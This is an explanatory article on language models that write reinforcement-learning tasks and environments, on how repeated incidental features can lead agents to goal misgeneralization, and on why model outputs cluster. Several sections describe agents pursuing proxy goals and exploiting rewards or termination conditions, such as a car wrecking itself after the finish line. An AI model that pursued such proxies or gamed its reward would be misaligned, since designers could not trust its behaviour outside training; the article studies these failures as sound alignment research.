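# Homogeneity in Tasks and Environments Written by Language Models

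## Training environments, and what it means to learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers used to write these worlds and their tasks by hand. Since about 2023, several research groups have instead used large language models to write them. These are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text, including working computer code.

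When a language model writes training tasks, they may vary less than the request allows. If a hundred obstacle courses share some feature that nobody asked for, an agent trained on them may learn to pursue that feature instead of the goal its designers intended. Evidence that language models repeat themselves when they write text does not by itself show that the environments they write are repetitive, or that such repetition has given agents wrong goals.

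### A robot and a platform

Suppose a robot in a simulator has to get onto a platform some distance away. At each time step, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and its own speed, and chooses an action, such as driving forward, turning or jumping. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, which could be 1 when the robot gets onto the platform and 0 at every other step. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the robot arrives, falls off something or runs out of time. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from its observations. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical parameters over many episodes.

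Training aims at the total reward of an episode, normally with later reward counting for less:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The rewards at successive ticks are r₀, r₁ and so on, γ (the discount factor) is between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the randomness in the world and the policy. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.67 if it arrives after 40 ticks and about 0.45 after 80, so the robot gets a higher V by taking the short route. The formula has no term for what the designer meant by the task. Two policies that collect the same reward in the training environments get the same V, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

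### The parts of an environment specification

All of this has to exist as code before training can start. A common format comes from the software library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium*, the successor to OpenAI's older Gym. Its two central functions are `reset`, which begins an episode, and `step`, which carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward. The pattern has lasted: *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, largely mirrors those calls. When Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write environments, they asked for `reset` and `step`, for separate reward and termination functions, and for a success check. A stripped-down specification for the platform task could look like this:

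```python
def reset():
    robot.place(x=0, y=0, facing="along x")
    platform.place(x=5, y=0)

def step(action):
    simulator.advance(action)

def reward():
    return 1.0 if robot.is_on(platform) else 0.0

def terminated():
    return robot.is_on(platform) or robot.has_fallen()

def get_success():
    return robot.is_on(platform)
```

The conditions that end an episode affect what the agent learns. Gymnasium separates termination, where the state of the world ends the episode (the robot has fallen), from truncation, where time runs out. The learning algorithm treats all future reward as zero after termination, but after truncation it uses an estimate of the reward that would still have come. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, the car can cross the line in a way that would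 wreck it a second later without losing any reward. If finishing the last lap only truncates the episode, the car has reason to drive as though the race went on.

The reward and the success check are the same in the toy code above, but in real specifications they usually differ. For the task "run forward", Faldor and colleagues suggest a reward for forward speed and for leg movements that resemble a natural run, since an agent learns faster when it is rewarded along the way. The success check only has to test whether the robot's position has passed some threshold. They argue that the check is harder to exploit because the agent never trains on it. But a language model writes the check too, and in their study with 50 participants, people's judgements of success agreed with it 72.7 per cent of the time, so a success rate from a generated check is a somewhat rough measurement.

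### Why researchers turned to language models

A simple way to get more than one environment out of such code is to replace the fixed numbers with ranges. The best-known early system to build on this was *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), which trained a two-legged walker on side-view obstacle courses while an algorithm made the courses harder. Five parameters described each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness. The researchers set each parameter's starting value, the size of each random change and the maximum by hand. Gap width, for instance, began in the range 0 to 0.8, changed by 0.4 at a time and could not exceed 10. The algorithm kept a new course only if the current walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, which excluded courses that were too hard or too easy. POET could combine these obstacles in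 endless ways and produced courses that direct training from scratch could not solve, but it could not add a door or a ball to kick because no parameter described either.

Getting past that limit by hand is slow because people must write new code for each new kind of task. In *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) write that automatic methods for robot manipulation had mostly varied the objects and their positions, while hand-made collections usually held only tens to hundreds of tasks. Their system started with 10 human-written tasks and used GPT-4 to bring the number above 100. In *Eurekaverse*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in robot locomotion, where designing a good sequence of training courses takes expertise that someone must supply again for every new domain. Policies trained on a human-designed set of courses improved quickly and then levelled off,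 which the researchers attribute to the small number of distinct terrains.

Faldor and colleagues wrote that over the preceding decade the bottleneck had moved from learning algorithms to the supply of data for varied tasks. Researchers who build generators have an obvious reason to say so, but POET's short list of parameters is a fairly concrete example of the problem. Language models looked like a solution because they can write programs, and an environment is a program. In Eurekaverse, the model writes Python code that fills in a grid of ground heights and a list of eight points for the robot to reach, so the possible courses are those that such programs can describe. One full run, including training, took about a day on eight graphics processors and cost around $15 in language model fees.

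Much of this work belongs to open-ended learning, in which a system keeps producing new tasks and learning to solve them, with no final task. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The system's products must keep becoming harder to predict from any fixed part of its history, but easier to predict as the observer studies more of that history. Random variation alone does not meet this definition. Their example is a television showing static, which stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. The same objection applies to a generator that only varies the colours and distances in one basic task.

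POET appeared in 2019, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) extended its approach. In 2023, *OMNI*, by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, introduced a language model to judge which tasks were worth learning, so that an agent would not spend its training on learnable but pointless variations, such as endless rearrangements of silverware. The paper called this judge a model of interestingness. The same year, *Voyager* had a language model propose the next task in Minecraft, given the player's surroundings, inventory and past successes and failures, and GenSim had one write the code for robot tasks, which its robots learned from generated demonstrations, without a reward. In 2024, OMNI-EPIC and Eurekaverse generated whole simulated worlds in code. By 2026, the agent in training was often a language model itself, and its environment was a set of software tools, a web page or a place to write and run code. *Agentic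 Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these newer environments and separates those that a generator writes as explicit rules or code from those that a neural network simulates as the agent acts. It finds that checks on whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that methods for measuring the diversity of a set of environments remain under-researched.

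### How an agent can learn the wrong goal

The second line of `reset` in the toy code puts the platform at y = 0, straight in front of the robot. A language model might write a thousand variations on this task, with different colours, floors, gaps and obstacles, and put the platform straight ahead in every one. The instruction was to reach the platform, with no direction specified. Straight-ahead placement would then be an incidental feature, a property of the training tasks that goes with success but isn't part of the intended goal.

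An incidental feature makes a proxy goal possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that leads to much the same best behaviour as the true one in most training situations, but to radically different behaviour in some new ones. For the robot, "get as far forward as you can" is a proxy goal. In all thousand environments, a robot that drives forward reaches the platform and receives a reward of 1, and so does a robot that looks for the platform and goes to it.

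They also give a test for whether an environment distinguishes between the two goals. If every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, training there can never discourage pursuit of the proxy. Moving the platform to y = 3 changes the result, because driving straight ahead then earns nothing. This is called a separating environment, and none of the thousand environments the imaginary generator wrote was one.

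If the robot did learn the proxy, the fault won't show until somebody moves the platform. The robot will then cross the gaps, keep its balance and drive past the platform. This is goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including a video-game agent that ran past the coin it had been trained to collect.

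Here, "goal" describes how an agent behaves and implies nothing about what goes on inside it. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be viewed as solving some task well, and they say the system need not represent the goal or want to pursue it. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and a policy optimizing some reward would be more likely to take the same path through that environment than an arbitrary, unoptimized policy would.

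### Wrong goal, wrong reward, lost skill

A robot can miss the platform for other reasons, which need different fixes. One is reward misspecification, where the reward code rewards something other than the intended goal. Suppose the language model had written `robot.x > 5` in the reward function instead of the toy code's `robot.is_on(platform)`. With the platform always at x = 5, both conditions would become true at nearly the same moment. Once the platform moves sideways, a robot that drives past it has correctly learned what the reward function rewards.

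On video this robot looks the same as the one with the wrong goal. Researchers can tell them apart by running the reward function in the separating environment. If it returns 1 for driving past, the reward is wrong, and if it returns 0, the reward is right and the robot learned something else. Researchers can often assume the reward is correct in hand-written benchmarks, but that seems unsafe for generated environments, because the model that puts every platform in the same place may also write reward code that relies on that placement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the environments that separate the two goals, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may go wrong in just those corner cases.

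The other possibility is a plain loss of skill, often called capability misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its past rewards. The reward had been correct throughout. By following the bot, the agent scored well below zero, which was worse than random behaviour, which usually scored 0 or 1.

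Incompetence and a wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world behaves and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should fix some incompetence, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

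Homogeneous tasks are likely to produce cases on the border between a wrong goal and a lost skill. A robot whose platforms have always been straight ahead may never have learned to turn, so it too would drive past a platform on its left. Shah and colleagues would not count this as goal misgeneralization, because they require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would bring out the ability. The definition in Langosco and colleagues has no such requirement and could well include this case. The stricter definition is more useful for generated environments, because anyone claiming that repetition produced a wrong goal should first show that the robot can turn.

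Langosco and colleagues name a related precondition, which is that training must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize a sequence of moves that fails at the first change. A generator that wrote the same course a thousand times would probably produce a brittle robot like this. The dangerous set of tasks here varies in most respects, enough to teach real competence, but stays fixed in one respect that nobody has thought to check.

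## How language models write tasks and environments

A feature like the straight-ahead platform can get into a set of environments in several ways. Besides the language model, a generator has a prompt, worked examples, a simulator, a store of earlier tasks and a series of filters, and any of these can keep a feature the same across environments. How much the model writes also varies a lot between generators. In OMNI-EPIC it writes almost everything that sits on top of the physics engine, while in Voyager it writes no part of the world.

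### OMNI-EPIC

Each cycle begins with the task archive. Every earlier task sits there as a description in English, together with its environment code and a record of whether the robot learned it. (The researchers start the archive off with three descriptions of their own.) The program picks one archived task at random and looks for the tasks most similar to it. To measure similarity, Faldor and colleagues run each task's description and code through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two tasks with lists a and b, they use the cosine similarity:

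similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The prompt includes the five most similar tasks that the robot has learned and the five most similar that it has failed to learn.

The researchers show the model similar tasks so that the next task is a manageable step from something the robot can already do. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks. When they filled the prompt with tasks drawn at random from the archive, it learned 5. When they left out the failed tasks, it learned 7, and the model went back to proposing tasks like those the robot had already failed. When the prompt didn't ask for tasks suited to the robot's current abilities, it learned none. They show only one run of each variant, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but the direction is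 plausible. These figures measure only whether the robot could learn the tasks, and choosing examples for their similarity could also make new tasks more like old ones.

A language model, Claude 3 Opus, then describes the next task in words, including where the objects are. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0, so it always picks the most likely next word. Two identical prompts should therefore produce nearly the same task, so most of the variety has to come from changes in the prompt, as the random pick lands on different tasks and the archive grows. Faldor and colleagues report that five runs from the same three starting descriptions produced clearly different environments, so these changes seem to be enough to make runs differ.

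The same model then receives the description and five worked examples, each pairing a task description with working code. It writes the environment as a Python program for PyBullet, an existing physics simulator. If the program crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model so it can repair the code. After five failed attempts, the system discards the task and asks for another. This loop removes code that doesn't run, but it doesn't catch a working program that always puts the target in the same place.

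A different model, GPT-4o, then acts as the model of interestingness. It judges whether the new task is interesting compared with the ten most similar ones in the archive. A task doesn't have to be novel to qualify, because it can also pass by being creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful to people, or not too easy for the robot. That is a fairly low bar, and GPT-4o rejected 1 of 23 tasks in the detailed run.

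Training starts only after that. The robot is a simulated R2D2 with six actions (move forward, move backward, rotate in either direction, jump or do nothing). It starts with a copy of the policy for the most similar task it has already learned and trains for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Starting from an earlier policy instead of from scratch raised the median share of tasks learned from 36.8 to 63.2 per cent. Each task gets its own policy, so OMNI-EPIC produces a set of specialists and no single agent trained on every task.

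The generated success check determines whether the robot has learned the task. If it hasn't, the model can revise the environment, for instance by simplifying the world or changing the reward. The published settings allow one revision, and if the robot still hasn't learned the task, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The archive then affects which tasks the model proposes next. In the run described in detail, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both. The robot also failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks about crossing platforms no longer involved pushing anything across them. Faldor and colleagues count this as a success because the system stopped wasting effort on something too hard, but a whole kind of task can also disappear from the training set this way without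 anyone deciding to exclude it.

### Voyager

Minecraft already has terrain, creatures, materials and rules for crafting items, so GPT-4 in *Voyager* only has to propose what the player should do next. Its prompt lists the player's surroundings, inventory, past tasks, health, hunger and position, as well as the time of day. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds background by generating and answering questions about the situation.

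The researchers leave some of this information out of the prompt at first. The prompt lists nearby creatures only after the player has completed five tasks, the type of landscape after ten, and health, hunger and time of day after fifteen. Early proposals therefore depend mostly on nearby blocks and a short list of basic materials and tools. This makes the player start with simple skills, but it also makes two runs likely to start in much the same way.

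GPT-4 reasons briefly about progress so far before proposing one task. It then writes JavaScript code that controls the player through a library called Mineflayer, according to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later study of the role of visual information in such systems. The prompt for writing this code includes the five most relevant programs from a skill library, where Voyager stores programs that have worked before.

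Voyager runs the program in the game and returns its errors and messages to GPT-4. In one published example, the model tried to make an acacia axe, the interpreter reported that no such item exists, and the next version made a wooden axe. A separate GPT-4 call acts as a critic. It reads the task and the player's state, decides whether the task is complete, and suggests changes if it isn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager records a failure and moves to another task. After a success, it stores the program in the skill library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description.

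This cycle adds skills to the library without using a reward function or updating a neural network's parameters. Repetitive tasks would therefore affect Voyager differently than OMNI-EPIC, by leaving it with a lopsided collection of skills. The argument about a policy learning a proxy goal from its rewards would not apply directly.

Much of the repetition in Voyager's tasks can be traced to the prompt its researchers wrote. They ask for as many diverse things as possible, but they also ask for each task as one short phrase in a set format, such as "Mine" followed by a quantity and a block, with similar patterns for crafting, smelting, cooking, killing and equipping. They rule out building or digging a shelter. *VoyagerVision* describes the prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. The researchers say the constraints are meant to keep tasks achievable and verifiable,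 which is reasonable, since a program can count iron ingots much more easily than it can judge a house.

In its headline result, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the systems it was compared with. A player could get most of these items with a narrow range of activities, so the count doesn't show that the tasks were varied. The only model setting that favored variety was a slightly higher temperature for proposing tasks, 0.1 instead of the 0 used everywhere else.

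### GenSim

In GenSim's tasks, a robot arm with a suction gripper picks up, puts down or pushes objects on a tabletop. Wang and colleagues define a task as a program plus a template for an instruction in everyday language, such as one about putting blocks in bowls. The program's reset function can choose new positions each time, so one task can produce many scenes.

In the goal-directed mode, a person names a task and the model writes the description and code. In the exploratory mode, the model also has to come up with the task. GPT-4 is given descriptions from the task library, which at first holds only the ten human-written tasks, and is asked for a sufficiently different task. It first writes a name, a list of objects and a summary, then writes the code using a few existing programs from the library as references. Working in two stages with several examples produced more working programs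 than asking for everything in a single prompt.

The generated program places the objects and specifies the goal and the instruction. Each action consists of a starting pose and an ending pose for the gripper, so GenSim can automatically produce the robot's training demonstrations from the goal.

Each new task must then pass three automatic tests in order. The code must have correct syntax, it must run (which catches objects the model made up), and the automatic demonstration must complete the task. A language model then compares the task with the library and helps decide whether to keep it. Finally, people can look at the result, which took them about ten seconds per task. More than half of the tasks passed.

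The human check matters because the automatic tests don't compare the instruction with what happens on the table. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the program should put a cylinder and then a block on a pallet. GPT-4 got the order wrong, and a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, a smaller open model, ignored the pallet. A program with the steps in the wrong order can still run and complete its own demonstration. The policy would then learn from an instruction that doesn't match the demonstration.

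GPT-4 builds new tasks from those already in the library. The first ten tasks included one about inserting a block into a fixture and one about putting blocks in coloured bowls, and GPT-4 produced a task that combined insertion with an order of colours. The library grew through this kind of recombination, which also ties the new tasks to the objects and movements of the first ten. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Code Llama on 100 of GPT-4's tasks, to use them as cheaper task writers. This improved the two models' code, but it would presumably also pass on any patterns in GPT-4's choice of tasks.

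### Eurekaverse

Eurekaverse, by Liang and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to write the shape of the ground in obstacle courses that a four-legged robot has to cross. The robot, the reward and the size of the course are fixed, so the model has less to decide than in OMNI-EPIC.

A course is 12 metres long and 4 metres wide, and the grid gives the ground height of each 5-centimetre square. The robot must reach the eight goals in order. The program also takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 that can widen the gaps or raise the obstacles. The researchers' prompt contains these rules, the robot's dimensions and one complete human-written example, a row of platforms over a pit. To get a varied first set, they send the same prompt many times with the temperature above 0.

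Before training, the system runs each program and applies two rough tests. Every point must be lower than 3 metres, and the ground must rise or fall by less than 0.8 metres (twice the robot's standing height) between goals. Over half of the programs pass. The system repairs some faults itself by moving goals that lie outside the course, flattening the starting area and widening obstacles that are too thin.

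Eight copies of the robot's policy then train in parallel, each on its own ten courses at ten levels of difficulty, so one round needs 80 programs. Afterwards, the system tests all eight policies on every course generated so far. It usually continues with the best policy and sometimes with the runner-up, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The courses that trained the winner become the parents of the next round. In the notation of Liang and colleagues, slightly simplified:

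θ_new ~ Λ(θ_old, θ_example)

Here θ_old is the program for a parent course, θ_example is the example material in the prompt, and Λ is the language model, from which the system samples a new program. The model also receives a report on how training went, with the number of goals reached, the separate parts of the reward, how often the robot's feet came too close to an edge, and statistics about the terrain. Its instructions are to make the course harder if the robot reached more than 80 per cent of the goals and easier if it reached fewer than 20 per cent. In between, the model should keep the difficulty and change the obstacles. The prompt also includes short descriptions of earlier courses, with a request to write something different. The cycle runs five times.

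Eurekaverse has no model of interestingness and instead keeps the courses that helped to train a good policy. This tests usefulness much more directly than a language model's opinion does, but it also narrows the range of parent courses. The 80 courses of the second round descend from the 10 that trained the best policy, or from at most 20 if the second-best policy's courses are also used. The request for different courses has to restore any variety lost in this step.

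Liang and colleagues print both the human-written example and a course that GPT-4o wrote in response. The model replaced the platforms with ramps that go up and down, which the researchers describe as distinctly different from earlier terrains. The obstacles are different, but their layout reuses the example's numbers. In both programs, each obstacle can shift sideways by up to 0.4 metres and vary in length by up to 0.1 metres, the first goal is half a metre before the end of the flat starting area, and the last goal is half a metre past the final obstacle. The prompt's rules require none of those numbers. One printed course isn't enough to show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can follow a request to be different and still copy features that nobody pointed out.

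The same program contains a mistake that the checks are meant to catch. Its seven ramps grow from 1 metre to 3 metres as difficulty rises. Above a difficulty of about 0.2, they no longer fit on the course, and the code would try to write heights beyond the end of the grid. Liang and colleagues list this as a common kind of error. The checks would not flag the copied layout, because it breaks no rule.

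Some sameness in Eurekaverse is deliberate. Eurekaverse asks for each course to test one skill by repeating one type of obstacle, because other courses will test other skills. Seven ramps in a single course are therefore intended, but a set made up mostly of ramp courses would not be.

### Environments for agents that use tools

Similar pipelines now produce environments for language model agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes one that produced 1,000 environments for reinforcement learning, each a program with its own database. The agent acts on them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to tools. The main change is scale, as τ²-bench and TheMCPCompany, two existing collections that the paper mentions, contain three and five environments.

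Suppose the environment is an airline's booking service. Its database contains flights, passengers and tickets, and its tools let the agent search for a flight, change a booking or issue a refund. The task might be to move a passenger to the cheapest flight on the following day. The agent's actions are calls to these tools, the state of the world is the contents of the database, and a program can check success by looking up which ticket the passenger now holds. In OMNI-EPIC, PyBullet determined what happens when a robot hits a box. The booking service needs no physics engine, because the generated code itself can determine what happens when somebody cancels a ticket.

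This gives the generator more freedom and more ways to repeat a feature unnoticed. If the database always lists the cheapest flight first, an agent that picks the first result will do as well as one that compares prices. A repeated feature like this is as easy to overlook as the platform at y = 0, and it could be in the data, the search tool or the wording of the tasks.

*Agent-World* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, takes more of its material from outside the model. It starts from descriptions of real tool servers and uses a graph of the tools to generate increasingly difficult tasks that a program can verify. Real services differ for reasons unrelated to a language model's habits, so this should make the subject matter more varied. It is less clear whether it would help with details such as the order of search results, which the generator may still have to fill in.

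The paper also contrasts environments that run as programs with environments that a language model simulates. In a simulated environment, the agent calls a tool and another model makes up the response, which falls under what Li and colleagues call neural synthesis. To look for homogeneity in a program, a person can read the code and find the line that fixes the order of the flights, but a simulated environment has to be run many times to see which responses recur. The simulating model's tendencies can also affect every step of an episode, not only its starting point.

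### Which parts the model writes and which parts people fix

The table covers the four systems whose cycles appear above in full.

| System | What the model writes | What people fixed | Who or what reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC | Task description, world, reward, ending conditions, success check | PyBullet, the robot and its actions, three starting tasks, five code examples | Python errors, GPT-4o as judge of interest, then training and the generated success check |
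| Voyager | Short text goals and programs for the player | Minecraft, the control library, the format of goals, the order in which information enters the prompt | Game messages and code errors, then GPT-4 as critic |
| GenSim | Task description, scene, goal and instruction | The tabletop simulator, arm and gripper, ten starting tasks | Three automatic tests, a language model, then people |
| Eurekaverse | Ground heights and eight goal positions | The robot, reward, course size and starting point, the example programs in the prompt | Two height tests and automatic repairs, then the performance of trained policies |

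A constant from any of these columns affects an agent in training the same way, whether the model chose it or copied it from an example. People who want to remove the constant need to know its source so they know what to change.

Sometimes the simulator or the file format limits variety. Eurekaverse can't produce a tunnel because each square of ground has only one height, and a better language model would not change that. Strictly speaking, this isn't homogeneity in the generator's output, since the request never allowed for tunnels, but it can still leave a gap in a robot's experience.

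In other cases, the prompt is responsible. Wang and colleagues found that many of GenSim's scenes contained more than seven objects, and they attribute the tendency to use several objects per scene to their own prompt. The copied numbers in Eurekaverse are harder to classify. A person chose 0.4 metres for the example, but the model reused it when it could have used another value, so the repetition depended on both the example and the model.

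Some features have no obvious source. Red, blue, yellow and green appear in many of GenSim's tasks. GPT-4 might favour those colours, or it might have picked them up from the ten starting tasks. Researchers could find out by changing the examples while keeping the same model, then changing the model while keeping the same examples. GenSim did compare several models on the same held-out tasks, but it scored whether the code worked, which doesn't show where the colours came from.

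The last column has a similar problem. Most of these reviewers look at one task at a time and check whether it runs, whether it is possible or whether the agent succeeds, so they can't detect a feature that a thousand tasks share. OMNI-EPIC's judge compares each task only with the ten most similar ones, and if all ten have the target straight ahead, so does nearly every task in the comparison. A person with the whole archive could find the pattern by writing a short script to plot where the targets are.

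## Why language-model outputs cluster

When neither the prompt nor the worked examples explain a feature that keeps coming back, the remaining suspect is the language model. Researchers have mostly studied its habits in ordinary text. They use the term mode collapse for the concentration of a model's outputs on a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most common value.)

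A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting, T, adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the model is writing the line of toy code that places the platform and has reached `y=`. It gives 0, which puts the platform straight ahead, a probability of 0.9, and 3 a probability of 0.1 (both probabilities are invented). At temperature 1, about 900 of a thousand courses will have the platform straight ahead. At temperature 0.5, about 988 will, and at temperature 0, which OMNI-EPIC used, all of them will.

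### Frequent patterns in the training text

These probabilities come first from pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. If most programs that place a target put it on an axis, a base model will give 0 a high probability after `y=`. A model that only reproduced the patterns in its training text would be roughly as repetitive as the people who wrote that text, so some clustering would remain even if later steps added none.

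Word frequency explains less of this clustering than one might expect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for a tree. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the winning answer also the most common word in general use among the answers given, which would usually be the case if models followed word frequency. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it accounted for only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable. The winner's share averaged 63 per cent across categories, compared with the 12 per cent expected from drawing the same answers in proportion to word frequency. The clustering probably depends on which answer tends to follow that kind of request, which a count of words across all text can't capture.

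Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the same clustering in base models, which continue a text but don't reliably follow instructions. The researchers therefore gave the models a sentence to finish, beginning "Here is a metaphor about time", and got comparisons as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put a typical chatbot opening, "Sure! Happy to help", before the same sentence, 87 per cent of the metaphors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river. Two other base models compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of cases. How varied a base model's answers are can therefore depend on the words that come before them.

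The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on example requests paired with good answers. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they later tested. Learning the format was enough to bring out a favoured comparison for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of outputs. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was between 1 and 12 per cent. The model didn't adopt added metaphors that compared the topic to food, such as "time is a sandwich".

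They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results support this a little less strongly, because the model did learn a food metaphor once the training examples contained five to seven copies. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of writing. Parikh supports the main point with a different method. Given about six popular answers for each category, base models already ranked the overall winner first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, where chance would give 17. Another of his results fits the conclusion less well. Asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The base version of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, never produced it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14 per cent. Fine-tuning can apparently sometimes turn an answer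 the base model rarely or never gives into the most common one.

Fine-tuning can also widen the range of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to the target by raising or lowering it. Whether outputs are too varied or too uniform depends on the model and the dataset.

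### Preference training

Developers usually go on to train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare or score answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This could push it towards odd text that happens to score well, so the training objective also penalises moving away from a reference model, normally the version from before this stage.

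Let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to some fixed request, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability, r(y) the reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training aims to maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Combining the sums gives

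−b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) ] )

The expression in square brackets doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution, p\*. The objective then equals b log Z minus b times the divergence of p from p\*. Only the divergence depends on p, so the best choice is to make it 0 by setting p equal to p\*:

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp( r(y)/b )

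If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model. An accurate reward that gives equally good answers the same score would therefore cause no clustering among them.

The account of why clustering happens anyway comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that raters favour familiar text because it is easier to read and process, and they call this typicality bias. They model the reward as an answer's real usefulness, u(y), plus a bonus for familiarity, with the reference model's own log-probability as the measure of how familiar an answer is:

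r(y) = u(y) + a log p_ref(y)

Since exp( (a/b) log p_ref(y) ) is the same as p_ref(y)^(a/b), putting this reward into the solution gives

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + a/b) exp( u(y)/b )

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is constant, so the shares are proportional to p_ref(y)^(1 + a/b). Suppose three answers have shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in the reference model, and that a equals b, so the exponent is 2. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new shares of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order is the same, but the leading answer's share has grown and the other two have shrunk.

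The effect on tied answers is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that it is built into the model and applies to whole answers. For two answers with reference shares p₁ and p₂, the rarer one can still become as likely as the other if its usefulness is higher by (a + b) log(p₁/p₂). An unusual platform placement has no such advantage. A rater looking at one obstacle course has no reason to score a platform at y = 3 above one at y = 0, because moving the platform only adds value across the whole set, and r(y) scores one answer at a time.

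The derivation holds, so the open question is whether a is positive. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with estimates for a of 0.57 and 0.65 under two different base models, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. This is decent evidence that a preference for typical text exists, but it doesn't determine the exponent, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Probable text may also be clearer, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

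Language models that act as judges can have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model that appeared to prefer its own writing actually preferred text that was easy for it to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself found that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. Replacing human raters with a model therefore probably doesn't remove the familiarity bonus, but a model's narrow writing isn't evidence that its judgements have narrowed to the same degree.

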